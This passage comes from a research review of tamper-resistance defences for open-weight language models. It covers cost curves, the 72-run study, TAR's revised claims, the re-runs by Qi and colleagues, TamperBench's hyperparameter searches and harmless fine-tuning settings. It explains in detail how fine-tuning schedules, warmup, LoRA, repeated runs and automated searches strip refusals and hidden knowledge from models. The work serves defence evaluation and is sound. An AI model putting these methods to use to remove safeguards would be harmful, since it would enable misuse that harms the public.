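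They applied each defence to Llama-2-7B-chat, Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B-β. They then fine-tuned every defended model on 9,000 harmful examples at peak learning rates of 1e-5, 3e-5 and 1e-4, for a total of 72 defended runs. As undefended controls, they ran the same attack on the four original models at the same three rates.

This setup was fairly favourable to the defences. For Vaccine, VAA, SDD and SAM-unlearning, Zloczower and colleagues chose the configuration that best combined low harmfulness with good capability. They did not adapt the attack to any defence, so any defence that failed did so under ordinary fine-tuning.

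### How to read a cost curve

Zloczower and colleagues saved 21 copies of the model in each run, from step 1 to step 3,375, and measured each copy's harmfulness and capability. In the plot of these scores, the horizontal axis shows the number of answer tokens the model has trained on, including repeats, on a logarithmic scale. The first point shows the model as released, because the learning rate at step 1 is zero.

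A defended curve that has the same shape as the undefended one but lies further to the right indicates that the defence delays the attack. In an invented example, the undefended model reaches a harmfulness of 0.3 after 100 steps and the defended model after 400. The defence has made the attack take four times as long, which may still be only minutes of computing. If both curves end at the same height, the defence only delayed the attack. A defended curve that levels off lower down could mean lasting protection or a ruined model, and readers need the capability curve to tell which.

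The method follows 2019 advice from Carlini and colleagues on tests with adversarial inputs. They recommended doubling the number of attack iterations and checking that the success rate does not rise, since few realistic attackers could run 100 iterations but not 1,000.

The learning-rate schedule distorts both ends of these curves. Fifteen of the 21 copies come from the warmup. By step 104, the learning rates add up to only about 16 times the peak rate, compared with about 52 times in a run planned for 104 steps. The left side of a cost curve can therefore make a defence look more durable than it would be against a short, well-planned attack.

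Late in the run, the cosine schedule lowers the learning rate so far that training almost stops. The last 1,083 steps are nearly a third of the run but contribute only about 6% of its summed learning rate. A curve may therefore flatten at the end because the updates have become tiny, and it might rise again in a longer run with a stretched schedule.

### What the 72 runs found

Harmfulness was higher at the end than at release in all 72 defended runs. The mean rise was 0.372 on StrongREJECT's 0-to-1 scale, and individual rises ranged from 0.022 to 0.520. The mean is more informative than the count of 72, because the count includes even a rise of 0.022, which would make little practical difference.

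Comparing the defended models with the undefended control is a stricter test. On Llama-3.1 at the highest learning rate, all six defended models ended within 0.013 of the undefended one.

Zloczower and colleagues conclude that most current defences delay harmful fine-tuning rather than prevent it. The delay seems to have been short, since in most defended runs harmfulness rose within the first epoch, over the same range of training tokens as in the undefended model. For those defences, a one-epoch test with a proper control would have been enough to show the problem.

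The table gives four results at a peak learning rate of 1e-4. Random guessing on the capability questions would score between 0.25 and 0.3.

| Model and defence | Harmfulness | Capability, release to end |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, Vaccine | 0.013 at release, 0.393 at the end | 0.451 to 0.537 |
| Zephyr, CTRAP | 0.028 at release, 0.521 at the end | 0.574 to 0.501 |
| Qwen3, VAA | Peak of 0.363, 0.241 at the end | 0.455 to 0.255 |
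| Zephyr, VAA | Never above 0.069 | 0.425 to 0.378 |

Vaccine clearly failed on Llama-2, since the attacked model became both more harmful and more capable. On Zephyr, CTRAP caused only part of the collapse it is designed to cause. The attacked model lost 7 points of capability but still performed far better than guessing.

VAA on Qwen3 came closer to the collapse that CTRAP aims for, although VAA is meant to preserve refusals. By the end of training, the model did no better than guessing. Its harmfulness had also fallen from its peak, probably because a broken model gives less useful answers to harmful requests too. An attacker would save copies during training and keep the most useful one, so the final harmfulness score understates the risk.

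VAA on Zephyr is the only clear case of a defence that held, with harmfulness no higher than 0.069 at any of the three learning rates. But before any attack began, the defence had lowered Zephyr's capability score from 0.664 to 0.425, removing more than half of the model's margin over guessing. All the attacks used purely harmful data, so it is unclear whether the model resists harmful training in particular or has become hard to train on anything. The trainability test that Rosati and colleagues require would distinguish between these two possibilities.

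### How far these results reach

Each run used a single random seed, and the three learning rates are different attacks rather than repeats of one, so an individual curve could look different if rerun. Chance is unlikely to explain a pattern across 72 runs, however. Four of the defence configurations were selected partly using the capability questions, so those questions are not an independent test.

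All the attacks used the same 9,000 examples, in the same order in every epoch. The experiment shows the effect of longer training on fixed data, but an attacker with more distinct examples might do better. It also covers only six of the fifteen defences that Zloczower and colleagues surveyed. They left out RepNoise, TAR and SEAM, among others. None of the six tested defences removes harmful information from the model's internal features.

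Zloczower and colleagues say they don't know whether VAA on Zephyr would survive an attack longer than three epochs.

### Harmfulness can return while the weights stay close

Zloczower and colleagues attribute the erosion to continued training carrying a model out of the region its defence protects. In *Safety Anchor*, Lu, Sha and colleagues (2026) show that it can also happen when the model gets no further from its starting point. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 500 harmful examples, with a penalty on the weights' distance from their original values. Between steps 60 and 600, that distance went from 0.90 to 0.88, while the share of test requests that the model answered harmfully rose from 8% to 73%.

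Anyone who had stopped this test at step 60 would have concluded that the penalty worked. Training length can matter even when the distance from the original model does not change, because many different sets of weights lie at the same distance. Here, the extra training evidently moved the model from a fairly safe set to a harmful one.

Lu and colleagues add that harmless training on film reviews moved the weights more than 2 units, over twice as far as the harmful run. A limit loose enough to allow that harmless run would also have allowed the harmful one. However, the harmless run had no distance penalty, and with one the model might have learned the task without moving so far.

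A penalty on changes to the model's internal vectors, the approach behind LDIFS, failed in a similar way. The harmful score rose from 12 at step 120 to 59 at step 480, even though the vectors had drifted about equally far at both steps.

Lu and colleagues attribute the failure to redundancy. A large model has so many adjustable weights that training can find another route to harmful answers when a defence blocks one. To test this, they restricted each update to a single randomly chosen input direction per weight matrix and trained on harmful data eight times, with different random directions. The harmful score exceeded 65 in every run. This weakens the case for defences that block a small set of "harmful directions", though Lu and colleagues did not test SaLoRA or any other projection method this way.

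They then fine-tuned defended models for up to 50 epochs on 1,000 examples, 100 of them harmful and the rest film reviews, at a learning rate of 1e-5. They report that models with existing defences exceeded a harmful score of 30 within ten epochs, some by epoch five. With a batch size of 32, ten epochs of this dataset take only about 310 steps.

The claim does not seem to apply to DeepAlign, which restricts changes to the first few words of an answer. In the main experiment, which used the same task and settings, DeepAlign scored 25.9 after 20 epochs, compared with 52.5 for Lisa, 59.8 for Booster, 61.4 for Vaccine and 67.8 for plain fine-tuning.

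### A penalty on the model's last internal state

Lu and colleagues propose a defence called Safety Bottleneck Regularization (SBR). A language model chooses each word from its final hidden state, the vector that the last layer produces. Whatever happens in the earlier layers has to pass through this vector to affect the answer. Before fine-tuning, SBR records the vector h_ref that the aligned model produces at the end of each of a few harmful questions, called anchors. During fine-tuning, it minimises

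L_task + λ · average of ‖h(x′) − h_ref(x′)‖² over the anchor questions x′

where h is the same vector in the model being trained. The main experiments used eight anchors and λ = 50.

After 20 epochs, the harmful score with SBR averaged 5.7 over four tasks, compared with 70.7 for plain fine-tuning. Average task accuracy was 78.2% with SBR and 78.1% without it, so SBR's safety did not come from a failure to learn the tasks. This nearly matched-accuracy comparison is more convincing evidence than most defences have.

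Lu and colleagues also applied the penalty at other layers. The harmful score was 76.8 with the penalty at layer 2 and 55.9 at layer 30. It fell to 5.8 only at layer 32, the last layer. Even two unconstrained layers after the penalty were enough for training to bypass it, which fits what Lee and colleagues found with frozen layers.

The 50-epoch run, in which SBR kept its harmful score low, lasted many more epochs than the three used by Zloczower and colleagues, but it had only about 1,560 steps. Even if the learning rate stayed constant, its sum over all steps would be about 0.016, roughly the same as in the weakest attack of the 72-run experiment and a tenth of the sum in the strongest. Lu and colleagues varied the strength of the penalty, the number of anchors, the model and the share of harmful data, but they report no results at a higher learning rate.

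SBR's protection may last, because its penalty acts at every training step. However, it directly controls only the state that produces the first word of an answer, and only for the anchor questions. Whether it protects the rest of the answer, or answers to other questions, depends on how well the model generalises from those few cases. Training at a higher learning rate would be a good test of this. SBR also needs a provider who controls the training, so it can't protect open weights.

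### TAR's step counts

*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, which introduced TAR, originally claimed in its abstract that attackers could not remove TAR's safeguards even after thousands of steps of fine-tuning, and described tests of up to 5,000 steps. In the revised experiments, the standard attack lasts 500 steps.

The revision followed an independent finding that TAR's resistance at 1,000 steps depended on the order of the training data. TAR's developers traced the discrepancy to a software fault that had overridden their random seeds, so the test attacks reused data orders from the model's resistance training. After fixing the fault, they repeated a 1,000-step attack with five different data orders. In all five runs, the attack made little progress for about 500 steps, and then the results varied.

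TAR prepares a model by simulating attacks of 64 steps, so 500 steps of resistance is about eight times the length it trained for. The developers also tried simulated attacks of 8, 16 and 32 steps, and found that longer simulations delayed the attacker for longer. This is good evidence both that a defender can extend resistance by preparing more and that the resistance depends on the length of attack the defender prepared for.

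In training, TAR's simulated attacks on biological knowledge used learning rates of 2e-5 and 4e-5. The test attacks used those two rates and a lower one, 2e-6, but none higher. Even within this range, TAR's developers report mixed results against LoRA and at some learning rates not used in training. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) has since challenged both TAR and SEAM.

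Most of TAR's reported resistance concerns knowledge, not refusal. Its developers measured hazardous knowledge with WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions that cover related expert topics without asking for anything dangerous. On the biology questions, Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 70.5% without a defence, where guessing would give 25%. After 26 kinds of attack, the average was 35.2% with TAR and between 61% and 66% with four simpler methods. TAR also lowered the general knowledge score from 67.3% to 54.7%, and where it kept biology scores low after an attack, the attacked model had usually lost much of its other knowledge.

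TAR did much worse at preserving refusals. After five attacks on the refusal version, the average attack success rate was 63.9%, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary model. Most of these attacks took only about 170 steps. The TAR version was also less safe before the attacks, at 31.4% compared with 14.7%. The figures of 500, 1,000 or 5,000 steps therefore don't show how long TAR can keep a model refusing.

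### Knowledge the model never acquired

Refusal is a behavior that limits how a model uses abilities it already has. Harmful fine-tuning can change that behavior without teaching the model anything about the subject, and five harmful examples were enough to do this to Llama-3.1-8B in tests by Lee and colleagues. Missing knowledge is harder to restore because an attacker has to supply the facts and train the model until it has learned them.

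O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this by filtering the knowledge out of the data before training began. They trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens. The stronger of their two filters removed every document containing at least two terms from a list related to hazardous biology, about 8% of the main training data. They report no loss of unrelated abilities.

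O'Brien and colleagues then trained the filtered models on 305 million tokens of scientific text about the missing subjects, in runs of up to 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted tampering better than models with other defences in all but one kind of test. The researchers report a more than tenfold improvement over earlier methods.

The comparison defence was circuit breaking, which scrambles a finished model's internal processing of harmful text. This hides knowledge the model has already learned, and further training can bring it back. Even fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia articles quickly undid the protection. Fine-tuning on the same articles did not change the filtered models' biology scores, presumably because those models had little hidden knowledge to recover.

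The table compares the training budgets behind these claims.

| Defence | What it protects | Steps tested | Examples shown, with repeats | Peak learning rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six hardening defences | Refusal | 3,375 | 27,000 | 1e-5 to 1e-4 |
| SBR | Refusal, with a penalty during training | About 1,560 | 50,000, a tenth of them harmful | 1e-5 |
| TAR, refusal version | Refusal | About 170 to 340 | 5,410 | 1e-5 to 4e-5 |
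| TAR, knowledge version | Hidden knowledge | 500 as standard | 32,000 at the usual batch size | 2e-6 to 4e-5 |
| Filtered training data | Knowledge never learned | Up to 10,000 | About 149,000 long passages | 2e-5 |

The filtered models were fine-tuned for by far the longest, but at only one learning rate, so the results don't show how they would fare at a higher one. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not very much in absolute terms. Someone who can run 100 steps can almost certainly run thousands more at little extra cost.

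O'Brien and colleagues expect the shortage of good training text to be the real obstacle for attackers. WMDP's questions and documents cost more than $200,000 to produce, and truly dangerous material could be harder to collect. If they are right, the number of training steps is a poor measure of an attacker's budget for teaching a model knowledge it lacks, and the amount of relevant text would be a better one. They say that nobody yet understands well how much better data helps an attacker.

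Filtering training data does not help much with refusal itself. O'Brien and colleagues tested models that another team had trained on data filtered to remove toxic and harmful content, and found that they did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered models. They tentatively suggest that a tendency to be toxic, or to comply with harmful requests, requires no precise facts and can emerge from almost any data. Scientific knowledge, by contrast, comes from a small set of documents that a developer can remove.

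The evidence for filtering comes from multiple-choice tests of fairly weak models that had no instruction training. Filtered models can also use information supplied in the prompt. When O'Brien and colleagues included a passage containing the answer, the filtered models did well on questions about the missing subjects. Adding circuit breaking prevented this at first, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning followed by questions with the passage supplied.

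## Independent re-runs and automated searches over training settings

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) re-tested RepNoise and TAR in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, mostly using attacks that the two defences were supposed to withstand. Rosati and colleagues had already reported that RepNoise fails at higher learning rates, so another failure there would have added little. After Qi, Wei and colleagues re-ran the TAR developers' attacks, the developers narrowed their claims.

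### Five runs of the same attack

The program that Rosati and colleagues used to attack RepNoise presented the training examples in a fixed order. At test time it always picked the model's most likely next word, so every run gave the same result. Qi and colleagues used the same program, released model, data, learning rates and judge, but shuffled the examples and ran each attack five times. The published scores fell within the range of the five runs. But at learning rates of 6e-5 and 8e-5, the most harmful of the five models was almost as harmful as an undefended Llama-2-7b-chat after the same attack.

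For TAR, they attacked the version meant to restrict knowledge of biological weapons, using 1,000 steps at a learning rate of 2e-5. They measured accuracy on WMDP's biology questions, where guessing gives 25% and the undefended model scores about 70%. The table compares the published results for both defences with the re-runs. Higher numbers mean the defence was less effective.

| Attack | Published result | Most successful of five re-runs |
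|---|---|---|
| RepNoise, 6e-5 or 8e-5, one epoch | Harmfulness 0.10 to 0.13 | Close to the undefended model |
| TAR, constant rate, batch size 32 | No recovery | Over 60% |
| TAR, constant rate, batch size 64 | About 45% | Over 60% |
| TAR, 30 warmup steps, then constant | No recovery | Over 60% |

Some of the other runs failed, so these defences did make the attacks less reliable. That helps little if the attacker can try again. If one run succeeds with probability q, at least one of n independent runs succeeds with probability

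1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

An attack that succeeds in 30% of runs has an 83% chance of succeeding at least once in five independent runs. A developer learns little from a few safe runs, because five failed attempts in a row are compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with an attack success rate as high as 45%.

### A gentler schedule broke TAR more reliably

Only one of the changes that Qi and colleagues made to the TAR attacks concerned the learning rate. One of the original attacks warmed up the rate over 30 steps and then held it constant. Qi and colleagues extended the warmup to 100 steps and followed it with cosine decay, keeping the same peak rate, data, batch size and 1,000 training steps. The attack then consistently recovered most of the model's accuracy, whereas results with the original schedule had varied widely between runs and some attacks had failed.

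The new schedule also has a smaller summed learning rate, at 500 times the peak (0.010) compared with 985 times the peak (about 0.020) for the original. So the limit on how far the weights could move was about half as large in the more successful attack. A developer who tested TAR only by raising the learning rate could have missed this failure.

Qi and colleagues traced the difference to the start of the run. In the original attacks, the loss jumped during the first few steps because the gradients were extremely large. They suspect these gradients caused big, unintended changes that damaged the model. With a 100-step warmup, the learning rate over the first ten steps averaged about a twentieth of the constant rate, and the loss fell smoothly. Much of TAR's apparent resistance may therefore have come from an unstable start to training, which ordinary warmup can fix.

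The exact mechanism is less certain. AdamW rescales gradients, so a huge gradient doesn't necessarily produce a huge step, but it can leave the running measure of gradient size too high for hundreds of steps, making later updates too small. A gradual warmup would weaken either effect. The comparison changed the warmup and the decay together, so it can't separate their effects, although the early jump in the loss points to the warmup.

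Another two attacks on TAR used the same learning rate, number of steps and batch size, but one trained all the weights and the other used LoRA. The LoRA attack largely broke the defence, as TAR's developers had reported. None of these comparisons varied the length of training, so they don't show whether TAR would have lasted longer under a different schedule.

### Trainers, data and prompts

Besides changing the training budget, Qi and colleagues replaced the original training programs with a widely used one from Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and training software. Attacks on both defences became more consistent, and the RepNoise model became as vulnerable as the undefended one.

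Part of the reason may be an error in the original RepNoise program. It computed the loss on every token, including the question and the blank padding that fills out short examples, so part of each update went into predicting text that didn't help the attacker. An attack labelled 8e-5 was therefore probably weaker than that learning rate suggests. Qi and colleagues describe the training program as the only difference in this comparison, but they report in their appendix that the new setup also sampled its test answers at random instead of taking the most likely words, which could explain some of the gap. Qi and colleagues also found that 75.3% of the test questions appeared in the data used to build the defence and to attack it.

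They then fine-tuned the RepNoise model on harmless data. One set of 100 examples taught it an obedient persona, and another contained ordinary instructions that earlier researchers had selected because they tend to weaken safety. After 25 epochs, or about 50 updates, the model had largely recovered its ability to answer harmful questions. The TAR model also regained most of its accuracy on the biology questions after training on the text its developers had used to preserve its other knowledge.

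Qi and colleagues argue that neither defence had removed the information, since training on data without that information could not have put it back. By the same reasoning, O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models do seem to lack the knowledge.

An early TAR model failed even without fine-tuning. Its accuracy was at chance when the questions were given as plain text and the most likely answer letter was counted as its answer. When Qi and colleagues put the same questions in Llama 3's chat format and extracted the answer from the full reply, accuracy was consistently above 45%. A later TAR model didn't have this problem, but it was overly sensitive to harmless biology questions.

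### How the defences' developers responded

Qi and colleagues consulted the developers of both defences to confirm their re-implementations were correct. TAR's developers asked them to use the later model, and most of the published results use it. In the acknowledgements, Qi and colleagues thank Domenic Rosati and three members of the TAR team for comments.

After correcting their random seeds, TAR's developers also revised the abstract of *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. The conference version claims resistance to hundreds of steps instead of thousands. Whether an attack of that length succeeds also depends on its schedule and whether it uses LoRA, so the claim does not guarantee resistance to all such attacks.

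Qi and colleagues say that both methods may still make attacks harder in some cases, and that later versions may do better. They object to broad claims of durability based on a narrow set of attacks. They compare a good claim to the TL-15 rating for safes, which certifies that a safe can withstand an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes.

### Why an average can hide a failure

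Suppose that researchers test a defence at ten combinations of learning rate and training length. These numbers are invented. At nine settings the attacked model has a harmfulness of 0.05, and at the tenth it has a harmfulness of 0.80. The average is

(9 × 0.05 + 0.80) / 10 = 0.125

If the undefended model scores 0.75 at every setting, the defence seems to have removed more than 80% of the harm. But an attacker who tries all ten settings and keeps the most harmful model gets 0.80, slightly more than without the defence. The next table shows what happens if the attacker tries only a random subset of the settings.

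| Settings tried | Chance of finding the weak one | Expected harmfulness of the best model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.125 |
| 3 | 30% | 0.275 |
| 5 | 50% | 0.425 |
| 10 | 100% | 0.80 |

The average is the right forecast for someone who picks one of the ten settings at random and tries no others. It is right for ordinary customers only if they use the settings in about the same proportions as the test.

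An average also depends on which settings the researchers include. If they add ten more runs at learning rates too low to change the model, each with a harmfulness of 0.05, the average falls to 0.0875 even though the defence hasn't improved. The worst case stays at 0.80, because adding runs can't lower a maximum.

In the version of the TAR evaluation that Qi and colleagues examined, the main table gave the mean over 28 attacks on biological knowledge. Twenty of these used the same kind of fine-tuning on one dataset, with different learning rates, optimizers, schedules and batch sizes. Only two used LoRA, and both broke the defence. They made up 7% of the average, although a real attacker could have chosen LoRA.

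A worst-case score also has drawbacks. It comes from a single run, which may have scored high partly by chance, and it tends to rise as researchers try more settings, so two defences are comparable only if researchers tried the same number of settings on each. A low score also doesn't show that a defence works at every setting, since it may fail at one between those tried.

### TamperBench: a search for each attack

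*TAMPERBENCH* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) runs the same set of attacks on every model and automates the search for the training settings that do the most damage. It cites a 2025 review led by Stephen Casper, which observed that developers often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, while the best defences withstand only several hundred when outsiders attack them.

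The main experiment covers 21 open-weight models with up to about 8 billion parameters. Five of them are versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with built-in defences, which Hossain and colleagues downloaded as released. Of the nine attacks, six use various forms of harmful data, two use harmless text from books, and one alters the vectors that represent the prompt instead of the model's weights.

For each fine-tuning attack on each model, a program called Optuna ran 40 trials, selecting new settings based on the results so far. The table gives the range of settings it could select.

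| Setting | Range searched |
|---|---|
| Peak learning rate | 1e-6 to 1e-3, on a logarithmic scale |
| Maximum steps | 16, 64, 128, 256, 512 or 1,024 |
| Schedule | Constant or cosine |
| Prompt format | Three kinds |
| LoRA rank, where used | 8, 16, 32 or 64 |

Hossain and colleagues searched over learning rates and also varied the maximum number of steps, which they say was to include longer runs. But they list the number of epochs as fixed at one, and with 1,350 examples and a batch size of 16, one epoch takes only about 85 steps. Their training software normally lets the step setting override the epoch setting, in which case a run of 1,024 steps would go through the data about twelve times. They don't explain how the two settings interact, so the length of the longest runs is a little uncertain.

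The listed settings don't include warmup, though the toolkit supports it. This gap is important for TAR because Qi and colleagues got much more reliable attacks by lengthening the warmup. TAR might have done worse in a search that included warmup.

To exclude models that training had badly damaged, Hossain and colleagues discarded every trial in which accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, fell by more than 10% of its value before the attack. Of the remaining trials, they kept the one with the highest StrongREJECT score. Without the accuracy limit, the most harmful version of Qwen3-8B after full fine-tuning scored 18% on MMLU-Pro, down from 59%.

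The search maximised harmfulness without applying this limit, so some of its 40 trials may have used settings that Hossain and colleagues later discarded. A search that accounted for both harmfulness and the limit might find stronger attacks. However, Hossain and colleagues used the same test to choose the best trial and to report its score, which makes the reported maximum slightly too high on average.

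### What the search found

At least one attack on each of the 21 models raised its harmfulness above 0.74 while staying within the capability limit. For undefended models with 7 or 8 billion weights, worst-case harmfulness was between 0.86 and 0.90. In smaller tests of 30 trials each, a 32-billion-weight Qwen3 model reached 0.88 and a 70-billion-weight Llama 3 model reached 0.93, so larger size gave no obvious protection.

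Built-in defences did little to change this. One of them, CRL, trains a model to give all harmful requests similar internal vectors, so that it can't produce detailed answers to them. CRL's worst case was 0.87, compared with 0.88 for the undefended Llama-3-8B-Instruct. It did better after harmless fine-tuning, averaging 0.26 compared with 0.35, which could be useful to a company worried about accidents.

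TAR lowered the worst case by 0.12, to about 0.76. After the harmful attacks, it still refused 38% of requests on average, compared with 10% for the undefended model. This is some evidence of real resistance. But before any attack, TAR's accuracy on MMLU-Pro was only 18%, compared with about 45% for the undefended model. Part of this gap came from answers that weren't in the requested format. When another model graded the answers by their content, TAR's accuracy rose only to 24%.

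Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences to three models themselves. The defences were Booster, CRL, SDD, TAR, T-Vaccine (a version of Vaccine that perturbs only selected layers), CTRL (which rewrites training answers to make them safer and more predictable) and RSN-Tune (which trains a small set of safety-related neurons). On Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, average harmfulness under Booster, CRL, SDD and RSN-Tune stayed within 0.04 of the undefended model's. TAR lowered average harmfulness from 0.85 to 0.79 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and had no effect on the other two models. T-Vaccine and CTRL reduced the Llama models' accuracy to below 10%, and attacks still brought average harmfulness to at least 0.70.

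Some of these failures count more against the original methods than others. Hossain and colleagues found no evidence that RSN-Tune worked even against harmless fine-tuning, with either their own code or the original code. They trained SDD at a learning rate of 2e-5, forty times the original rate, because the original rate produced almost no defence. The learning rate evidently matters when building a defence as well as when attacking it.

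### Tuning the defences too

The comparison so far favours the attacks, because each attack got 40 trials while the defences mostly used default settings. Hossain and colleagues therefore searched the settings of Booster and of a simplified TAR that simulates only one attack step. They tuned both against a weakened LoRA attack with at most 64 steps and 2% harmful data. At 64 steps, the model would see about 1,000 examples, roughly 20 of them harmful.

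Tuning helped against this attack. Booster lowered harmfulness from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on the base version of Llama-3-8B. The simplified TAR lowered harmfulness from 0.39 to 0.22 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. In five of six cases, tuning also reduced the defence's damage to the model's general ability.

When Hossain and colleagues switched back to the strong LoRA attack, harmfulness was at least 0.82 for every defence, tuned or not. A developer who had tested tuned Booster on Qwen3-8B against only the weak attack would have thought the problem was nearly solved.

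The strong attack had both a higher share of harmful data and a higher limit on steps, so the comparison doesn't show which one defeated the defences. Running the 2% mixture for 1,024 steps would be an easy way to find out. The main results give only the best trial's score for each attack and model, so they show that a defence fails somewhere in the range, but not how harmfulness changes with the learning rate or the number of steps. A developer who wants to know which settings a provider could safely allow still needs to sweep both.

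### Comparing different kinds of attack

*Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, including Rosati, 2025) is another broad comparison. It tests leading methods for unlearning and safety fine-tuning against two kinds of attack: prompts designed to get round the defence, and tampering, which changes a model's weights or internal vectors.

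They found that models' resistance to the various attacks lay in a low-dimensional subspace, so a few numbers could account for most of the differences. The success of some tampering attacks also correlated with the success of held-out prompt attacks. A fine-tuning test can therefore give some evidence of how well a model resists prompt attacks, even if nobody outside the company will ever fine-tune it.

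These findings offer some hope that evaluators won't have to run every possible attack. But they concern different kinds of attack, and similar results across kinds don't guarantee similar results across learning rates. For example, TAR's two results, with and without a long warmup, came from attacks that most people would consider the same kind.

The amount of harmful data probably also matters. Hossain and colleagues based their LoRA attack on one by Che and colleagues that used 64 harmful examples. In a separate test on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, 70 trials with 64 examples reached a harmfulness score of about 0.63. Letting the search choose among three optimizers did not raise the score, but using 3,000 examples raised the best score to around 0.7.

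### Is the attacker's effort realistic?

One could object that a worst-case search measures a rare threat, since few real attackers would run 40 trials for each of several attacks. Many people who misuse open models have little expertise, and a defence that stops most of them might prevent much harm even if an expert could defeat it.

The search takes little computing, however. Forty trials spread evenly over the six possible training lengths would take about 13,300 steps and process some 213,000 examples. That is roughly as much training as eight of the three-epoch attacks that Zloczower and colleagues ran, though testing each model takes further computing. The attacker also needs no special skill, since the toolkit runs the whole search with one command.

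Attackers also have the advantage of time. Zloczower and colleagues point out that the developer commits to a defence before release, and the attacker chooses a training budget afterwards, with access to the weights. The released weights never change, so attackers can keep searching for training settings that defeat the defence for as long as they like. Only one person has to succeed, because that person can publish the settings or the finished model for others to use.

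The objection is stronger for dangerous knowledge than for refusals. Anyone can see whether a model has stopped refusing, but an attacker has to know which answers are correct to pick the best of 40 models that all give confident answers about a technical subject. Researchers can use WMDP's answer key, but an attacker without expertise might not recognise the successful run.

The provider of a fine-tuning service can limit the settings, notice a customer who submits 40 similar jobs, and test each model before handing it over. A worst-case search for such a service should therefore use only as many attempts as the provider would allow.

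### A precedent from image recognition

Researchers in adversarial robustness met the same problem years earlier. They study adversarial examples, which are images changed slightly so that a classifier mislabels them. An attacker usually finds these changes by taking many small gradient steps that increase the classifier's error while keeping the image close to the original. The attack therefore has a step size and a number of iterations, just as fine-tuning has a learning rate and a number of steps.

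In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini and colleagues (2019) recommend doubling an attack's iterations to see whether its success rate rises. They also recommend plotting success against the number of iterations and continuing until the curve levels off. They note that the number needed is generally inversely proportional to the step size. An attack with a small step size and few iterations can thus fail because it stops too early, as can a fine-tuning attack that stops after 100 steps at a low learning rate.

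In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) re-tested a defence whose developers had reported that their classifiers still labelled 48.4% of images correctly under attack. Accuracy fell to 20% with 50 attack iterations and to 10% with 250, and further iterations made no difference. Repeating the attack three times per image lowered accuracy to 7%. They then switched to a method that starts from a heavily altered image and works back towards the original, and a few repetitions lowered accuracy to 0%.

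The curve had levelled off at 10%, so the attack would have passed the doubling check, but the remaining 10% was not real robustness. A plateau shows that one attack has reached its limit, but a different attack might still succeed. In the fine-tuning experiments, changing the random seed or switching to LoRA had a similar effect.

Some evaluations give nearly the same result under stronger attacks. In *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024), doubling the iterations from 100 to 200 for most attacks raised the success rate by only 0.02%, and adding other kinds of attack raised it by 0.08%.

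An image attack can change the picture only up to a fixed limit, so extra iterations eventually stop helping. Fine-tuning has no such limit when the attacker owns the weights, and extra training can eventually ruin the model. The useful curve for fine-tuning therefore tracks the highest harmfulness reached so far among saved models that have kept their general ability. Developers can apply the doubling check to that curve and to the number of trials in a search. If a weak spot covers 5% of the possible settings, the chance of missing it is 13% with 40 random trials and less than 2% with 80.

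## Harmless fine-tuning: when the settings alone keep a model safe

Unlike an attacker, a company that fine-tunes a model on its own support transcripts wants a learning rate, batch size and number of epochs that do as little damage as possible to the model's safety. If these settings keep the model's refusals intact, the company may not need a special defence. Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025) argue in *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning* that poor settings cause much of the damage that others have blamed on harmless fine-tuning itself.

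### Fewer unsafe answers without a defence

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues found that fine-tuning on ordinary instruction data such as Alpaca could weaken refusals, and that higher learning rates and smaller batches generally did more damage. Kim and colleagues took their default learning rate of 2e-5 and batch size of 8 from that paper, then varied both.

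They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat and Llama-3.2-1B on about 14,400 examples from Dolly. They varied the learning rate, the batch size, and the number of gradient accumulation steps, which determines how many batches contribute to each update. When a change slowed learning, they added epochs to compensate. They then gave each model 520 harmful requests and counted every answer without a refusal phrase as unsafe.

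Llama-2 gave 83 unsafe answers (15.96%) with the default settings and 24 (4.62%) with the best settings. The table shows this result and those for two other datasets. The last dataset has only ten examples, none explicitly harmful, which teach the model to be absolutely obedient. GPT-4o assigned the judge scores, which range from 1 (safe) to 5. MT-Bench is a general test of how well a model follows instructions, scored from 1 to 10.

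| Training data | Settings | Unsafe answers | Judge score | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolly | Default | 15.96% | 1.59 | 4.46 |
| Dolly | Best found | 4.62% | 1.34 | 4.89 |
| Dolly | Moving average | 2.70% | 1.02 | 4.33 |
| Alpaca | Default | 18.46% | 1.63 | 4.98 |
| Alpaca | Best found | 8.08% | 1.34 | 4.67 |
| Alpaca | Moving average | 3.08% | 1.05 | 5.38 |
| Obedient persona | Default | 45.77% | 3.21 | 3.03 |
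| Obedient persona | Best found | 0% | 1.02 | 3.03 |
| Obedient persona | Moving average | 0% | 1.00 | 4.62 |

Kim and colleagues emphasise the fall from 16% to about 5%, which is the Dolly result for Llama-2. Other models also improved a lot but ended up less safe. On the same requests, Qwen2.5-3B went from 63.5% to 13.3% and a 3-billion-weight Phi-3 model from 49.0% to 18.3%. Better settings prevented most of the damage, but they left enough in these two models that a defence might still be worthwhile.

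Kim and colleagues think that large, noisy updates push a model out of its safety basin. In their runs, models whose weights moved further tended to give more unsafe answers. When they added random noise to the weights instead of training, safety disappeared at a noise level of 0.004, while the MT-Bench score declined slowly. With LoRA, 3.7% of answers were unsafe after training on Dolly, slightly fewer than with the best settings for full fine-tuning.

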